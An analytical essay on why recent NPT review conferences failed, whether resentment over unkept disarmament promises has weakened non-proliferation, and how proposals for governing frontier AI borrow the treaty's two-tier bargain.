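Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that the conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 each deadlocked over a single regional issue. He concludes that review conferences cannot ignore such issues but should not focus on them. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), discussing Iran and Ukraine, similarly warns that deadlock is almost certain when governments ask a consensus body to take sides in a current war.

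Elbahtimy attributes the failures to more than the clashes over the Middle East and Ukraine, which he says "masked a wide disappointment" with drafts that many delegations thought weak. By the last night in 2026, he writes, cuts to the draft had made even the treaty's traditional supporters indifferent to whether the conference adopted it. Reaching Critical Will also reported that many delegations expressed concerns about the final draft in their closing remarks.

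Imagining each conference without the regional dispute helps test the two views. In 2022 the parties would almost certainly have adopted a document, since everyone but Russia was ready to. In 2015 they probably would have, because the three objectors cited only the Middle East plan as their reason. The answer for 2026 is less clear. Viet told reporters it would not be accurate to say that the parties had agreed on everything except one paragraph, and Chatham House thinks that North Korea or Zaporizhzhia might have caused a breakdown if Iran had not. In 2005 the parties would still have had to settle whether the promises of 2000 counted.

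If the disputes had remained but the five nuclear-weapon states had offered firm cuts and dates, Russia would still have refused to accept text saying that Ukraine should control the Zaporizhzhia plant, and the United States and Iran would still have fought over the bracketed paragraph. Better disarmament language might have persuaded Egypt to accept a later date for the Middle East conference in 2015, but Egypt had wanted action on Israel for twenty years and had little reason to give up that demand.

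These comparisons support Goodman's account of the immediate causes of the last three failures. At each of those conferences, the non-nuclear states complained that the disarmament text was weak, but most were prepared to accept it, and they did not bring down the conference over it. The division into two classes existed at all eleven conferences, including the five that produced agreements, so it cannot by itself explain why only some failed.

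Goodman's description of the disputes as regional is less persuasive. The Middle East resolution was part of the deal that made the treaty permanent. In 2026 Iran complained that two nuclear-armed states had bombed the safeguarded plants of a state that is not allowed the bomb, and some other delegations agreed that this was contrary to the treaty's principles. The Americans saw a member that breaks its safeguards agreement as the treaty's central concern. Neither side could easily have treated its complaint as a distraction from the review.

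But the delegations did not split by class in these disputes. In 2026 Gulf Arab states, none of which has nuclear weapons, argued against Iran, while Russia helped remove wording that Japan and South Korea wanted. In 2015 Canada, a non-nuclear state, sided with the United States and Britain, and Russia supported the Arab plan for a conference.

Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment gives a third explanation in Panda, Reif and colleagues (2026), *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?*. He attributes the failures mainly to growing discord among Russia, the United States and China. That fits 2022 and much of 2026 better than 2015, when the main dispute was between the United States and Egypt. Chatham House's example of the 1985 conference supports him. The superpowers' arsenals were near their peak and Israel had bombed a safeguarded reactor in Iraq four years earlier, but the United States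 and the Soviet Union worked together to get a text adopted. The five nuclear-weapon states still cooperate when they want to, as they did in 2026 to weaken the disarmament section.

Disappointment probably matters indirectly, because few governments will use much influence to save a document they do not value. If the 2026 draft had contained what Ireland or Mexico wanted, they and others would have had a strong reason to press Washington and Tehran to compromise. Elbahtimy's account of the mood on the last day supports this, but it is one observer's impression, and nobody can tell whether more pressure would have moved either side.

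### Attempts to reform the review process

Many parties think better organisation could prevent some of the conferences' failures. The preparatory meeting of May 2025 came close to agreeing on a package of reforms. Ireland had spoken for 49 states that wanted more transparency and accountability. *Documents from the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee* (Reaching Critical Will, 2025) lists two versions of the draft decision, dated 5 and 8 May, so the negotiators had revised it once. *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* (Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball, 2025) reports that disputes among some of the nuclear-weapon states, including China, emerged on the final day and prevented agreement.

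Viet took up part of that work in 2026 with the sessions for questioning the five about their national reports. Under his third revision, these would have taken place at every review conference, with the United Nations disarmament office collecting questions from other governments in advance. Elbahtimy considered this the most concrete proposal in the draft, and one the five had collectively been reluctant to accept. The fourth revision kept the sessions only for the next cycle, dropped the word "interactive" and moved them into a "private plenary", an undefined term that probably meant excluding campaigners and international organisations.

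When the conference failed, the United States proposed saving the seven paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported the proposal, Russia rejected it, and China objected to a "selective approach" to the draft, according to the United Nations. Chatham House attributes the proposal to Viet and lists Iran as another opponent, but the official account describes it as American. China's objection follows from how a package deal works, because a state that has accepted an unwelcome paragraph in return for something else loses out if the others can keep that paragraph and drop the rest. Blocking the proposal also spared China and Russia from answering questions about their arsenals.

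The parties also turned down a change to the timetable. On 21 May the Netherlands, speaking for 31 mostly European states, proposed stricter time limits for speakers, an agenda that carries over from one meeting to the next, a standing bureau of chairs, and a first draft early in every conference (United Nations, 2026). The group also wanted two preparatory meetings instead of three and a review conference in 2030, to recover the time lost in the pandemic. Viet found no consensus for this the next morning. The parties scheduled the twelfth review conference for New York in 2031, after preparatory meetings in Vienna from 10 to 21 July 2028, in Geneva in 2029 and in New York in 2030.

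A carry-over agenda would have prevented the lost weeks of 2005. It would have done little in 2022 or 2026, when the delegations had time to negotiate but their governments did not want to compromise. Viet had already used an early draft, which brought the parties closer than many had expected but not to agreement.

The parties could go further by returning to the 1985 method of recording disagreements in the text. An outcome document could state that most parties expressed concern at Iran's breaches, that many condemned the attacks on its plants, and that Iran disagreed with the first statement and the United States with the second. That would give readers an honest account of the conference. It would also need the consent of the states it singled out, and a government that refuses to accept criticism in the text may also refuse to be named as dissenting from it. In 1985 the United States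 and Britain preferred an agreed text to none, but it is not clear that the United States or Iran did in 2026.

Keeping wars out of the document, as Goodman and Chatham House suggest, would make agreement easier. But many Europeans would see a text that left out an occupied nuclear plant as worthless, and Iran's neighbours would say much the same about one that left out Iran's enrichment. Viet's cuts partly tested this approach, and they made the document harder to oppose but less valuable.

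### Whether a missing document matters

Some diplomats and experts said before the 2026 conference that it could succeed without a final document. The treaty stays in force without one, and inspectors still visit plants in Japan and Brazil. Elbahtimy calls this a "self-soothing argument". He thinks a treaty's strength depends on its members' continued political acceptance as well as its text. In his view, three failures show that members no longer agree on what the treaty is for or how to sustain it.

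Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The American delegate went further in his closing speech, suggesting that the review process might have lost its relevance. Both had reasons to speak strongly, since Viet had just lost the agreement he had worked for and the American was blaming Iran. Panda is milder, describing the treaty as "not broken, but bent", and is reassured that its members still regard it as essential sixteen years after their last agreed text. Six months after the conference, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

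The record partly supports the relaxed view of these failures. After the failed conferences of 1980, 1990 and 2005, the parties reached agreement at the next conference or the one after, and several important states joined the treaty soon after the 1990 failure. Successful conferences have also achieved little on disarmament, because the five nuclear-weapon states have not kept most of the promises they made in 2000 and 2010. They would probably not have kept most of a new list either.

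The failures still hurt the non-nuclear states. Their newest agreed standard for judging the five nuclear-weapon states is the 2010 plan, which will be 21 years old by 2031. As Kimball points out, the 2026 text would have reaffirmed the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010 at a time when the nuclear-weapon states are moving away from them. The failure in 2026 also harms non-proliferation, because the final draft would have encouraged every state to accept the Additional Protocol and urged all parties to make sure the IAEA had enough money and political support.

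The 2026 text probably would not have helped. Chatham House considers it a significant weakening of earlier commitments. InDepthNews (2026) published a harsher judgement, that the draft had lost almost every meaningful disarmament commitment before the last night of talks. If the parties had adopted it, a nuclear-weapon state could have cited "constructive dialogue" as the latest agreed meaning of progress, and South Africa would have had to argue that the stronger words of 2000 still counted. The United States faced that argument in 2005, when it was trying to abandon the earlier commitments.

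Rejected drafts can also be useful. The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy expected the failed 2022 text to serve as an informal reference point because it showed how far almost all the parties had been willing to go. The 2026 draft is less useful in this way because Viet never asked the parties whether they accepted it.

On the evening the conference failed, Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, told reporters that the General Assembly's First Committee might take up some of its unfinished business. The committee deals with disarmament and can create mandates for new work. Its members decide by vote, so Iran, Russia and the United States could not veto a proposal there. They could still refuse to take part in whatever it set up, as all five nuclear-weapon states did when the Assembly negotiated the ban treaty.

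## Whether resentment has weakened non-proliferation

A failed review conference does little harm unless governments behave differently afterwards. Many critics of the five nuclear-weapon states believe they do. These critics claim that because the five have not kept their disarmament promises, non-nuclear-weapon states are more likely to seek nuclear weapons, leave the NPT or refuse to help enforce it. The first two are much riskier for a government than the third. A bomb programme takes years and may bring sanctions or air strikes, and a government that leaves the treaty makes its neighbours expect it to build a bomb. Abstaining in a vote or declining a new inspection agreement carries very little risk. Resentment could therefore lead many states to abstain without leading any to build a bomb.

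Fear of a nuclear power is a different motive from anger at its broken promises. India's leaders cited China's warheads to justify India's, and they would have felt threatened even if China had never promised to disarm.

### What the studies tested

Knopf's *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012) is the most systematic attempt to work out whether disarmament and non-proliferation are linked. Knopf sorted the arguments on both sides into five groups (security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology) and compared them, but ran no statistical test. In a direct link, what the nuclear powers do prompts another state to build a bomb. In an indirect link, their neglect of disarmament leads other states to withhold help with enforcement, which makes it easier for a third country to build one.

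Knopf found that neither side's arguments cover every case. Sceptics say that regional rivals drive proliferation, but the rival is sometimes a nuclear-weapon state, as China is for India. He infers that some link between disarmament and non-proliferation probably exists and that its strength varies. *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress* (2013), his International Security summary for policymakers, gives fairness as the strongest reason to expect a link. He argues that the nuclear powers ask other states to accept new duties while neglecting their own, and that people who feel cheated may refuse to cooperate even when refusing hurts them. Knopf expects the benefit of disarmament to be modest. His method can show that a link is plausible but cannot measure it, and a foreign ministry may not react to unfairness as a person does.

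In *US nuclear weapons and non-proliferation*, Kroenig (2016) tested whether the size of the American arsenal from 1945 to 2011 was related to whether other states explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether they gave sensitive nuclear help to non-nuclear states, and how members of the United Nations Security Council voted on non-proliferation. After controlling for security, economic and political factors, he found no relationship between arsenal size and any of these behaviours.

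This is good evidence that cutting warheads does not by itself discourage proliferators, but weaker evidence about resentment. The NPT came into force in 1970, so for the first 25 of the 67 years Kroenig studied, the United States had not yet made a promise under it. Knopf adds that non-nuclear states care less about warhead numbers than about signs that the five nuclear-weapon states mean to keep their weapons indefinitely. The American stockpile shrank sharply under President George W. Bush while his government disowned some of the thirteen steps of 2000, so Kroenig's measure improved as the complaints grew. Kroenig also did not test the effect on states' refusal of stricter inspections.

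Ford, who defended the American record on Article VI, made a simpler version of Kroenig's argument in *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation?* (New Paradigms Forum). He wrote that proliferation problems had mostly worsened over two decades while the superpowers' arsenals were plummeting. That comparison leaves out South Africa, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which all gave up weapons early in that period.

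According to Reif (2013), a 2009 American commission on nuclear strategy, which included several prominent conservatives, doubted that American nuclear cuts would influence North Korea or Iran. But it warned that other nations might not support non-proliferation if the nuclear powers took no further steps.

### Whether membership restrains anyone

Resentment can do much damage only if the treaty restrains some states. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that six of thirteen statistical studies linked the treaty with less proliferation. The other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

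The main difficulty in measuring the treaty's effect is selection bias, because states that do not want a bomb join more readily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 78 of 80 states with no interest in a bomb join, as do 10 of 20 states that want one. Suppose also that the treaty has no effect, and that three in every ten states that want a bomb start a programme whether or not they join. Members would still start programmes at a much lower rate, 3 in 88 compared with 3 in 12 for non-members.

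| | States | Want a bomb | Start a programme | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 88 | 10 | 3 | 3.4% |
| Non-members | 12 | 10 | 3 | 25% |

In this example, treaty members appear about seven times less likely than non-members to start a nuclear weapons programme, even though the treaty has changed no state's behaviour. Measuring the treaty's real effect would require comparing only states that want a bomb equally, but governments hide how much they want one.

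Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), tried to correct for this. They used countries' observable characteristics to estimate how likely each was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then matched members with very similar non-members. In the matched sample, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members, about a sixth as high.

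CSIS calls this the most credible statistical answer so far. A hidden difference between the two groups could still explain the result, though Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that it would have to be large. A secret wish for a bomb might well be large enough. Researchers also disagree about when secret programmes began and ended, and with so few cases, changing one or two can alter the result.

The selection argument has a gap too, because a country remains bound by the treaty when its government changes. The Shah's Iran ratified the NPT in 1970, and the Islamic Republic inherited its obligations nine years later. Even if the first government joined because it had no plans for a bomb, the treaty can restrain a later one, or at least expose its violations. The statistics make it likely that the treaty has helped, but they don't show by how much.

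### Seeking weapons

The list of nuclear-armed states has barely changed in thirty years. According to Scheinman, South Africa left it and North Korea joined. Not all of the treaty's members have complied in that time. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes, and the IAEA judged that a Syrian site Israel bombed in 2007 was very likely an undeclared reactor. But CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards.

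States have not consistently given up weapons programmes when the nuclear powers were disarming. Sweden ended its weapons work in the 1960s and South Korea in the 1970s, while the superpowers' combined arsenals were still growing. Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its programme, the same year the United States said it no longer supported all thirteen disarmament steps agreed in 2000. The timing does fit for Argentina and Brazil, which opened their nuclear plants to each other's inspectors in the early 1990s, as the Cold War arsenals shrank. But both countries had also recently replaced military governments with civilian ones.

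Brazil is a useful test because it resented the treaty enough to stay out until 1998. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016), a book on the strategic causes of proliferation, quotes Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." His navy was secretly enriching uranium at the time, so he had reason to play down any interest in a bomb. Still, Brazil never built one, and decades of complaint about the treaty did not create a military threat that it needed a bomb to deter.

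The most open talk of new national weapons now comes from American allies, who complain less about disarmament than almost anyone. Polls regularly find that about 70 per cent of South Koreans favour a national bomb. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament in March 2025 that his country should look at options involving nuclear weapons, and spoke of protection by France's. In December 2025 an unnamed official in the Japanese prime minister's office told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons. None of the three governments has adopted a weapons programme, and Tokyo quickly repeated its pledge not to possess them.

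These people doubt that the United States would fight for them. Some advocates in Seoul argue that North Korea's arsenal is an "extraordinary event" that would let South Korea withdraw lawfully under Article X. Faster American disarmament would not address their concern and might deepen it, a possibility that Knopf calls a reverse linkage. He led a research project on security guarantees and found that allies judge them less by the size of the American arsenal than by the quality of the relationship and the chance to consult. Allied confidence has fallen since 2025 although the American stockpile has stayed about the same size, which supports his finding.

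### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the treaty, and it did so while suspected of cheating. The publisher's summary of Kaplow's book, in William & Mary's *Professor Kaplow Publishes New Book*, describes near-universal membership and high compliance despite repeated warnings that the treaty would collapse.

In 1992 inspectors found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. After the IAEA asked to see two waste sites, North Korea gave its first notice of withdrawal from the treaty in March 1993. It accused the agency of bias and objected to American military exercises with South Korea. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it blamed American hostility and a critical resolution that the IAEA board had adopted four days earlier. It also said it had no intention of making nuclear weapons,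 but it tested one in 2006.

Neither of North Korea's withdrawal announcements was based on Article VI. North Korea did fear American nuclear weapons, and removing some of them seems to have helped. The United States withdrew its warheads from South Korea in 1991, and within months the North signed the safeguards agreement it had put off since joining the treaty in 1985. But the inspections that followed exposed the missing plutonium, which showed that removing the warheads had not ended the programme. No other state has left the treaty since.

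### Iran since June 2025

Iran is the member most likely to be next. Its dispute with the inspectors began long before anyone bombed its plants. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. Israel attacked the next day, and American bombers joined nine days later. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates a finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's conduct after the strikes. But delegates were arguing over the board's finding at the review conference in May 2026, so at least one finding must be earlier.

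Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites ever since. Before the strikes it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The agency's rules call for inspectors to check such material every month, according to the Russian news site The Insider, and by mid-November 2026 they had not done so for seventeen months. The agency also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to an AP report in the Daily Excelsior, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the strikes began. The only plant they have inspected since then is the Bushehr power station.

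Iran gives two kinds of reason for refusing inspections. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said in September 2026 that safe access to bombed plants was "materially impossible". In November its mission in Vienna made a broader case, published by the Iranian news agency Young Journalists Club. The mission argued that the United States sits on the IAEA's board and would learn whatever Iran told the inspectors, and that nobody could guarantee it would not use the information to choose targets. It also pointed out that Iran's safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime. Washington had threatened further strikes and offered up to $20 million for information on the programme, so the worry has some basis. But a government hiding material for a bomb would give the same reasons, and outsiders cannot tell the difference without inspections.

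President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which makes access a bargaining chip. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi instead proposed "gradual, technical steps" in November, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

The debate about leaving the treaty has grown since the second, longer war, which began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli attacks that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called on the authorities to consider withdrawal and review Iran's defence doctrine. *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, links such calls to lost confidence in safeguards after the attacks. Bills to withdraw are already before parliament. Kommersant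 reported on 23 November that Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's security committee, said parliament could pass one quickly if the leadership decided to leave.

Iran's leadership has not decided whether to withdraw from the treaty. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said in September that Khamenei's religious decree against nuclear weapons still stood and that the decision on withdrawal would depend on American behaviour (Xinhua, *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior*, 2026). The foreign ministry's spokesman said in late November that Iran remained a party and considered itself bound by the treaty (Fakti, *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*). Russia, Iran's most useful friend on the Security Council, does not want Iran to leave.

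None of these officials, as reported, gave the unkept disarmament promises as a reason, even though Iran has complained about them at review conferences for twenty years. Abolfazl Zohrevand, a member of the same parliamentary committee, argued in TASS's *Iran actually no longer NPT member after strikes on its nuclear facilities* that the strikes and the killing of Iranian scientists had "pushed" his country out. The ambassador to Pakistan came closest to complaining about the bargain. In Tehran Times' *Iran-US message exchanges continue through Qatar and Pakistan, envoy says*, he acknowledged public pressure to leave and argued that membership had brought restrictions without tangible benefits.

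Iranians who want a bomb can also point out that the United States has attacked Iran, which has none, and has left North Korea alone since it tested one. This argument is about safety and would hold even if the five nuclear-weapon states had cut their arsenals to a few hundred warheads each. The treaty's two classes still matter here, because a nuclear-weapon state bombed plants that a non-nuclear member had opened to inspection. Other governments may conclude that the information they give inspectors could help an attacker. So far none has reduced its cooperation with the agency for that reason.

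### Refusing to help

The Additional Protocol is the clearest test of whether resentful states withhold cooperation. The IAEA drew it up after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme partly in buildings next to those they were checking. Under the protocol, a government must report its nuclear material and also activities such as uranium mining and making centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit at short notice and take samples to look for undeclared work.

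More than 140 states have brought the Additional Protocol into force, including persistent critics of the nuclear powers such as Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa. Brazil and Egypt are the most important refusers that openly link their refusal to the treaty's inequality. Egypt will not accept further duties while Israel stays outside the treaty. Brazil tied its refusal to disarmament in its 2008 defence strategy, but it also has centrifuge designs to protect. In 2004 it kept inspectors from seeing its centrifuges in full, and the protocol would make such limits harder to impose. Refusal has also done Brazil little harm, because it already belongs to a joint inspection agency, set up with Argentina in 1991. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group accepted membership of that agency as an alternative to the protocol for states buying enrichment technology.

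Russia and the United States agreed to New START two years after Brazil published its strategy, and Brazil did not change its position. The treaty may have been too small a step to count, but there is little sign that a lack of disarmament was the main obstacle.

Votes on Iran in the IAEA's 35-member board give a second test.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005, finding of non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
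| February 2006, report to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| June 2025, finding of non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| September 2026, report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The nuclear powers' record on disarmament was no better in February 2006 than five months earlier, but Russia and China now supported the resolution. In September 2026, after a failed review conference and attacks that many non-aligned governments condemned, fewer members abstained than in 2025, although Russia and China voted against. Seats on the board rotate every year, so the totals are only loosely comparable. Still, they do not show that resentment has eroded support for action against Iran.

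The Security Council is unlikely to act on the 2026 report because Russia and China oppose it, according to the Arms Control Association. Their vetoes block enforcement more effectively than the Non-Aligned Movement's abstentions do. Enforcing states also have their own reasons for leniency. Kaplow (2022), in the chapter *Enforcement* of his book *Signing Away the Bomb*, used membership data and found that violators belonging to more non-proliferation agreements were less likely to face severe penalties. He argues that enforcing states use membership to infer what a violator wants, and so to judge whether punishment would change its behaviour.

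Of the effects critics attribute to resentment, only states' refusal to help with non-proliferation has real support, and the evidence for it is modest. Brazil and Egypt have declined to accept stricter inspections and have cited the bargain's inequality as a reason, though each has others. Rivalry, fear of attack and doubt about outside protection explain the known weapons programmes, North Korea's exit and Iran's threat to leave better than unkept promises do.

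## Proposals for a similar bargain over frontier AI

Although NPT members still argue about the treaty's fairness, people who write about artificial intelligence often take it as a model. They worry mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They fear that future models could help someone make a biological weapon, or that people could lose control of the models. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) gives nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as examples of global risks the world has governed before. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü used to head the international chemical weapons inspectorate.

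*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some study the 1940s, when physicists tried to keep fission research secret and governments discussed international control of the bomb. Others borrow ideas about deterrence, propose an agency like the IAEA, or look at how regulators oversee nuclear power stations. Hatz finds that the more recent works tend to compare AI with later stages of nuclear history, including the NPT.

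The comparison with the NPT depends largely on hardware. Companies train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips, which very few firms can make. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, likens this training to enriching uranium, because both need scarce equipment in large, visible facilities. He thinks the chips are easier to control. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group monitors has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies.

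Critics reply that AI is software with uses across the whole economy, that private companies develop it, and that it changes faster than institutions can. Governments also disagree about how dangerous it is, whereas Hiroshima had shown everyone what a nuclear bomb could do. Controls on hardware have limits too. Hatz notes that chips give off no radiation for an inspector to detect. A developer can also pass on a model's capability without shipping any hardware by publishing its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which has no close parallel in nuclear history. Hatz answers that even a loose comparison can be useful, because we can learn from seeing which nuclear policies would fail for AI. That is a good reason to study the history, but the case for copying the NPT still depends on chips resembling uranium.

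In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have run all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They argue that the superpowers could agree on the NPT only after each had become vulnerable to the other, and that rivals will not regard an AI plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

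### Chips for states that accept inspection

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement comes closest to the NPT in form. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that complied with the standards of a new International AI Agency. The agency would write the standards, check compliance and help spread the benefits of frontier AI, much as the IAEA does for nuclear energy.

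Belfield bases his supply rule on Article III, which requires safeguards on the material a state buys. His version is stricter because it would require the state's whole system of regulating frontier AI to pass. That is closer to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 condition, which covers all of a buyer's nuclear material.

The suppliers would form the upper tier. Belfield names the United States and four of its allies or partners: Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A buyer such as Brazil would give up the freedom to train frontier models without oversight. In a developed version of the scheme, its companies would have to notify the government before very large training runs, assess the risks in advance and let outsiders test the results, and its government would track advanced chips. In return, Brazil could buy the chips and would get help with skills and computing infrastructure.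 Most of its computing would be unaffected, since Belfield wants to control only about one chip in 400,000 worldwide.

Moving between tiers would be easier than under the NPT, because any state could improve its regulation and apply again. Advanced chips go out of date within a few years, so suppliers could enforce the agreement by withholding the next generation.

Inspection would also be more equal, because the agency would monitor companies in every member state, including the United States. It would start with remote checks that show whether chips are running an unreported training job without revealing what the job is, and might later send inspectors to data centres. But the penalty for failing would be losing chips, which Brazil would have more reason to fear than the United States, whose companies design most of them.

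Belfield accepts that critics could accuse his agreement, like the NPT, of setting up an unfair divide. He expects large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent any limit on their access. He also thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely than one that includes it. He replies that export controls already restrict the world market and will continue, and that his agreement would at least give China a way to regain access. This is a fair answer to China, which American controls already shut out, but not to countries that can buy chips now and would lose that access.

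In the same paper, Belfield also suggests that the United States, its allies and the largest AI companies could eventually carry out frontier training runs together, which would make the upper tier more distinct. He compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries receive technology and contracts according to what they pay. Japan would then own a share of the most capable systems, while Brazil would probably be a customer. The Secure Chips Agreement would require the United States to regulate its own companies, but not to give up its lead or share control of the chip supply.

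### Shared benefits and a club of allies

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, relies on the same control over chips but pays more attention to what other countries would receive. The title refers to Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which led to the IAEA. O'Keefe, who once worked at OpenAI, proposes that member states regulate frontier AI at home to a common safety standard, share its benefits, and act together to keep non-members from acquiring high-risk systems.

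The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, and most states willing to accept the terms could join. Any member could develop frontier AI if it met the standard. The formal division would therefore be between members and outsiders, and outsiders could lose access to advanced chips, large-scale cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models. In practice, few members besides the United States could afford to build such models.

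The countries that gained most from frontier AI would have to contribute to programmes for other countries. O'Keefe suggests cheap access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. Like Article IV of the NPT, his plan does not specify how much countries must contribute, but he would let the likely recipients lead the drafting of the commitments. He concedes that some people in poorer countries think the IAEA's programmes have fallen short.

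He also warns that a state might accept chips and model weights and then leave. Benefits should therefore strengthen the country that receives them but remain safe if it breaks the agreement. These aims conflict. If Kenya received its own data centre, it could leave the agreement and keep the data centre. A subsidised subscription to a model running in Virginia would be safer for the club, because the Americans could cut it off, but it would leave Kenya more dependent.

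O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly. Each would instead write the common standards into its own law. Experts from a central organisation would inspect the results, and members would review one another, as members of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, already do. The most powerful members would also use their intelligence services and diplomacy to catch lapses, so the United States would both undergo review and help enforce the standards. A state that persistently failed could be expelled and lose its access to frontier hardware and software.

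Some American policy proposals are more openly hierarchical. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to support useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing. CNAS (2025) also proposes helping Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates build data centres, with safeguards to stop them overtaking the United States. Other countries would get AI services while the United States explicitly planned to stay ahead, whereas Article VI asks the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament.

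The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a harsher "strategy of control" that would keep the most advanced AI within a small club of American allies. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American export rule had sorted every country into three groups on similar lines, but the Trump administration moved to repeal it in 2025.

Emery-Xu and colleagues call their proposal "NPT+", after the treaty. As Hatz describes it, it would let advanced AI spread to a limited extent, set norms for its use and share the benefits. It might need less intrusive monitoring than a ban. Hatz also cites their warning that any scheme run by a club of advanced states may deepen global inequality, as critics say the nuclear regime has.

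### Deterrence between rivals

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at every mental task. According to Hatz, they propose that the United States keep dangerous AI from rogue actors, deter rival powers, and use AI to become more competitive.

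"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one country tried to build a superintelligence and dominate the others, its rivals could sabotage the data centres it needed. Each country would know this and hold back. The paper's non-proliferation proposals would protect chips and model weights from theft or diversion and build safeguards against misuse into the models.

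The upper tier would consist of the powers able to threaten one another's AI projects, chiefly the United States and China. Fear of sabotage would restrain them, rather than a commitment like the NPT's Article VI. Rogue actors would be denied dangerous AI and would not be parties to any exchange. None of the three parts makes an offer to a country such as Indonesia, which is neither a rival power nor a rogue actor.

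The two security aims also conflict. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that deterrence by sabotage needs AI projects secure enough to keep out criminals but open enough for rival governments to watch and attack. If a company protected its weights well enough to stop China's spies, China would find it harder to judge the company's progress. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. The difficulty is real, although they favour a global halt and so have a stake in finding fault with the alternatives.

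Barnett and Scher also describe a national project in which the United States would race to build advanced AI and then control its development everywhere. This is the most unequal of the designs, with one state in the upper tier and no negotiated terms for anyone else. They attribute the idea to scenarios published by others and consider it unacceptably dangerous. They rate the risks of losing control of AI, of war and of lasting authoritarian rule as high, and only the risk of misuse by criminals or terrorists as low.

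### One rule for every state

Several proposals would avoid creating two tiers of states by forbidding the dangerous activity to everyone. In June 2026 Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, called in the online magazine Persuasion for an international ban on superintelligence. Each member, starting with the United States, would make sure that nobody built it on its territory. Members would respond to any attempt by an outsider with export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence. Miotti compares the checks on compliance to the "trust but verify" approach of nuclear diplomacy but does not say who would carry them out.

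A prohibition on superintelligence would still allow large inequalities in less advanced AI. Miotti wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026) that ControlAI had given congressional offices a draft bill under which AI development for defence and economic competition would continue. The United States could therefore keep its lead in everything short of superintelligence. The degree of inequality would depend on where lawmakers draw the line for superintelligence, which is harder to define than a nuclear explosion.

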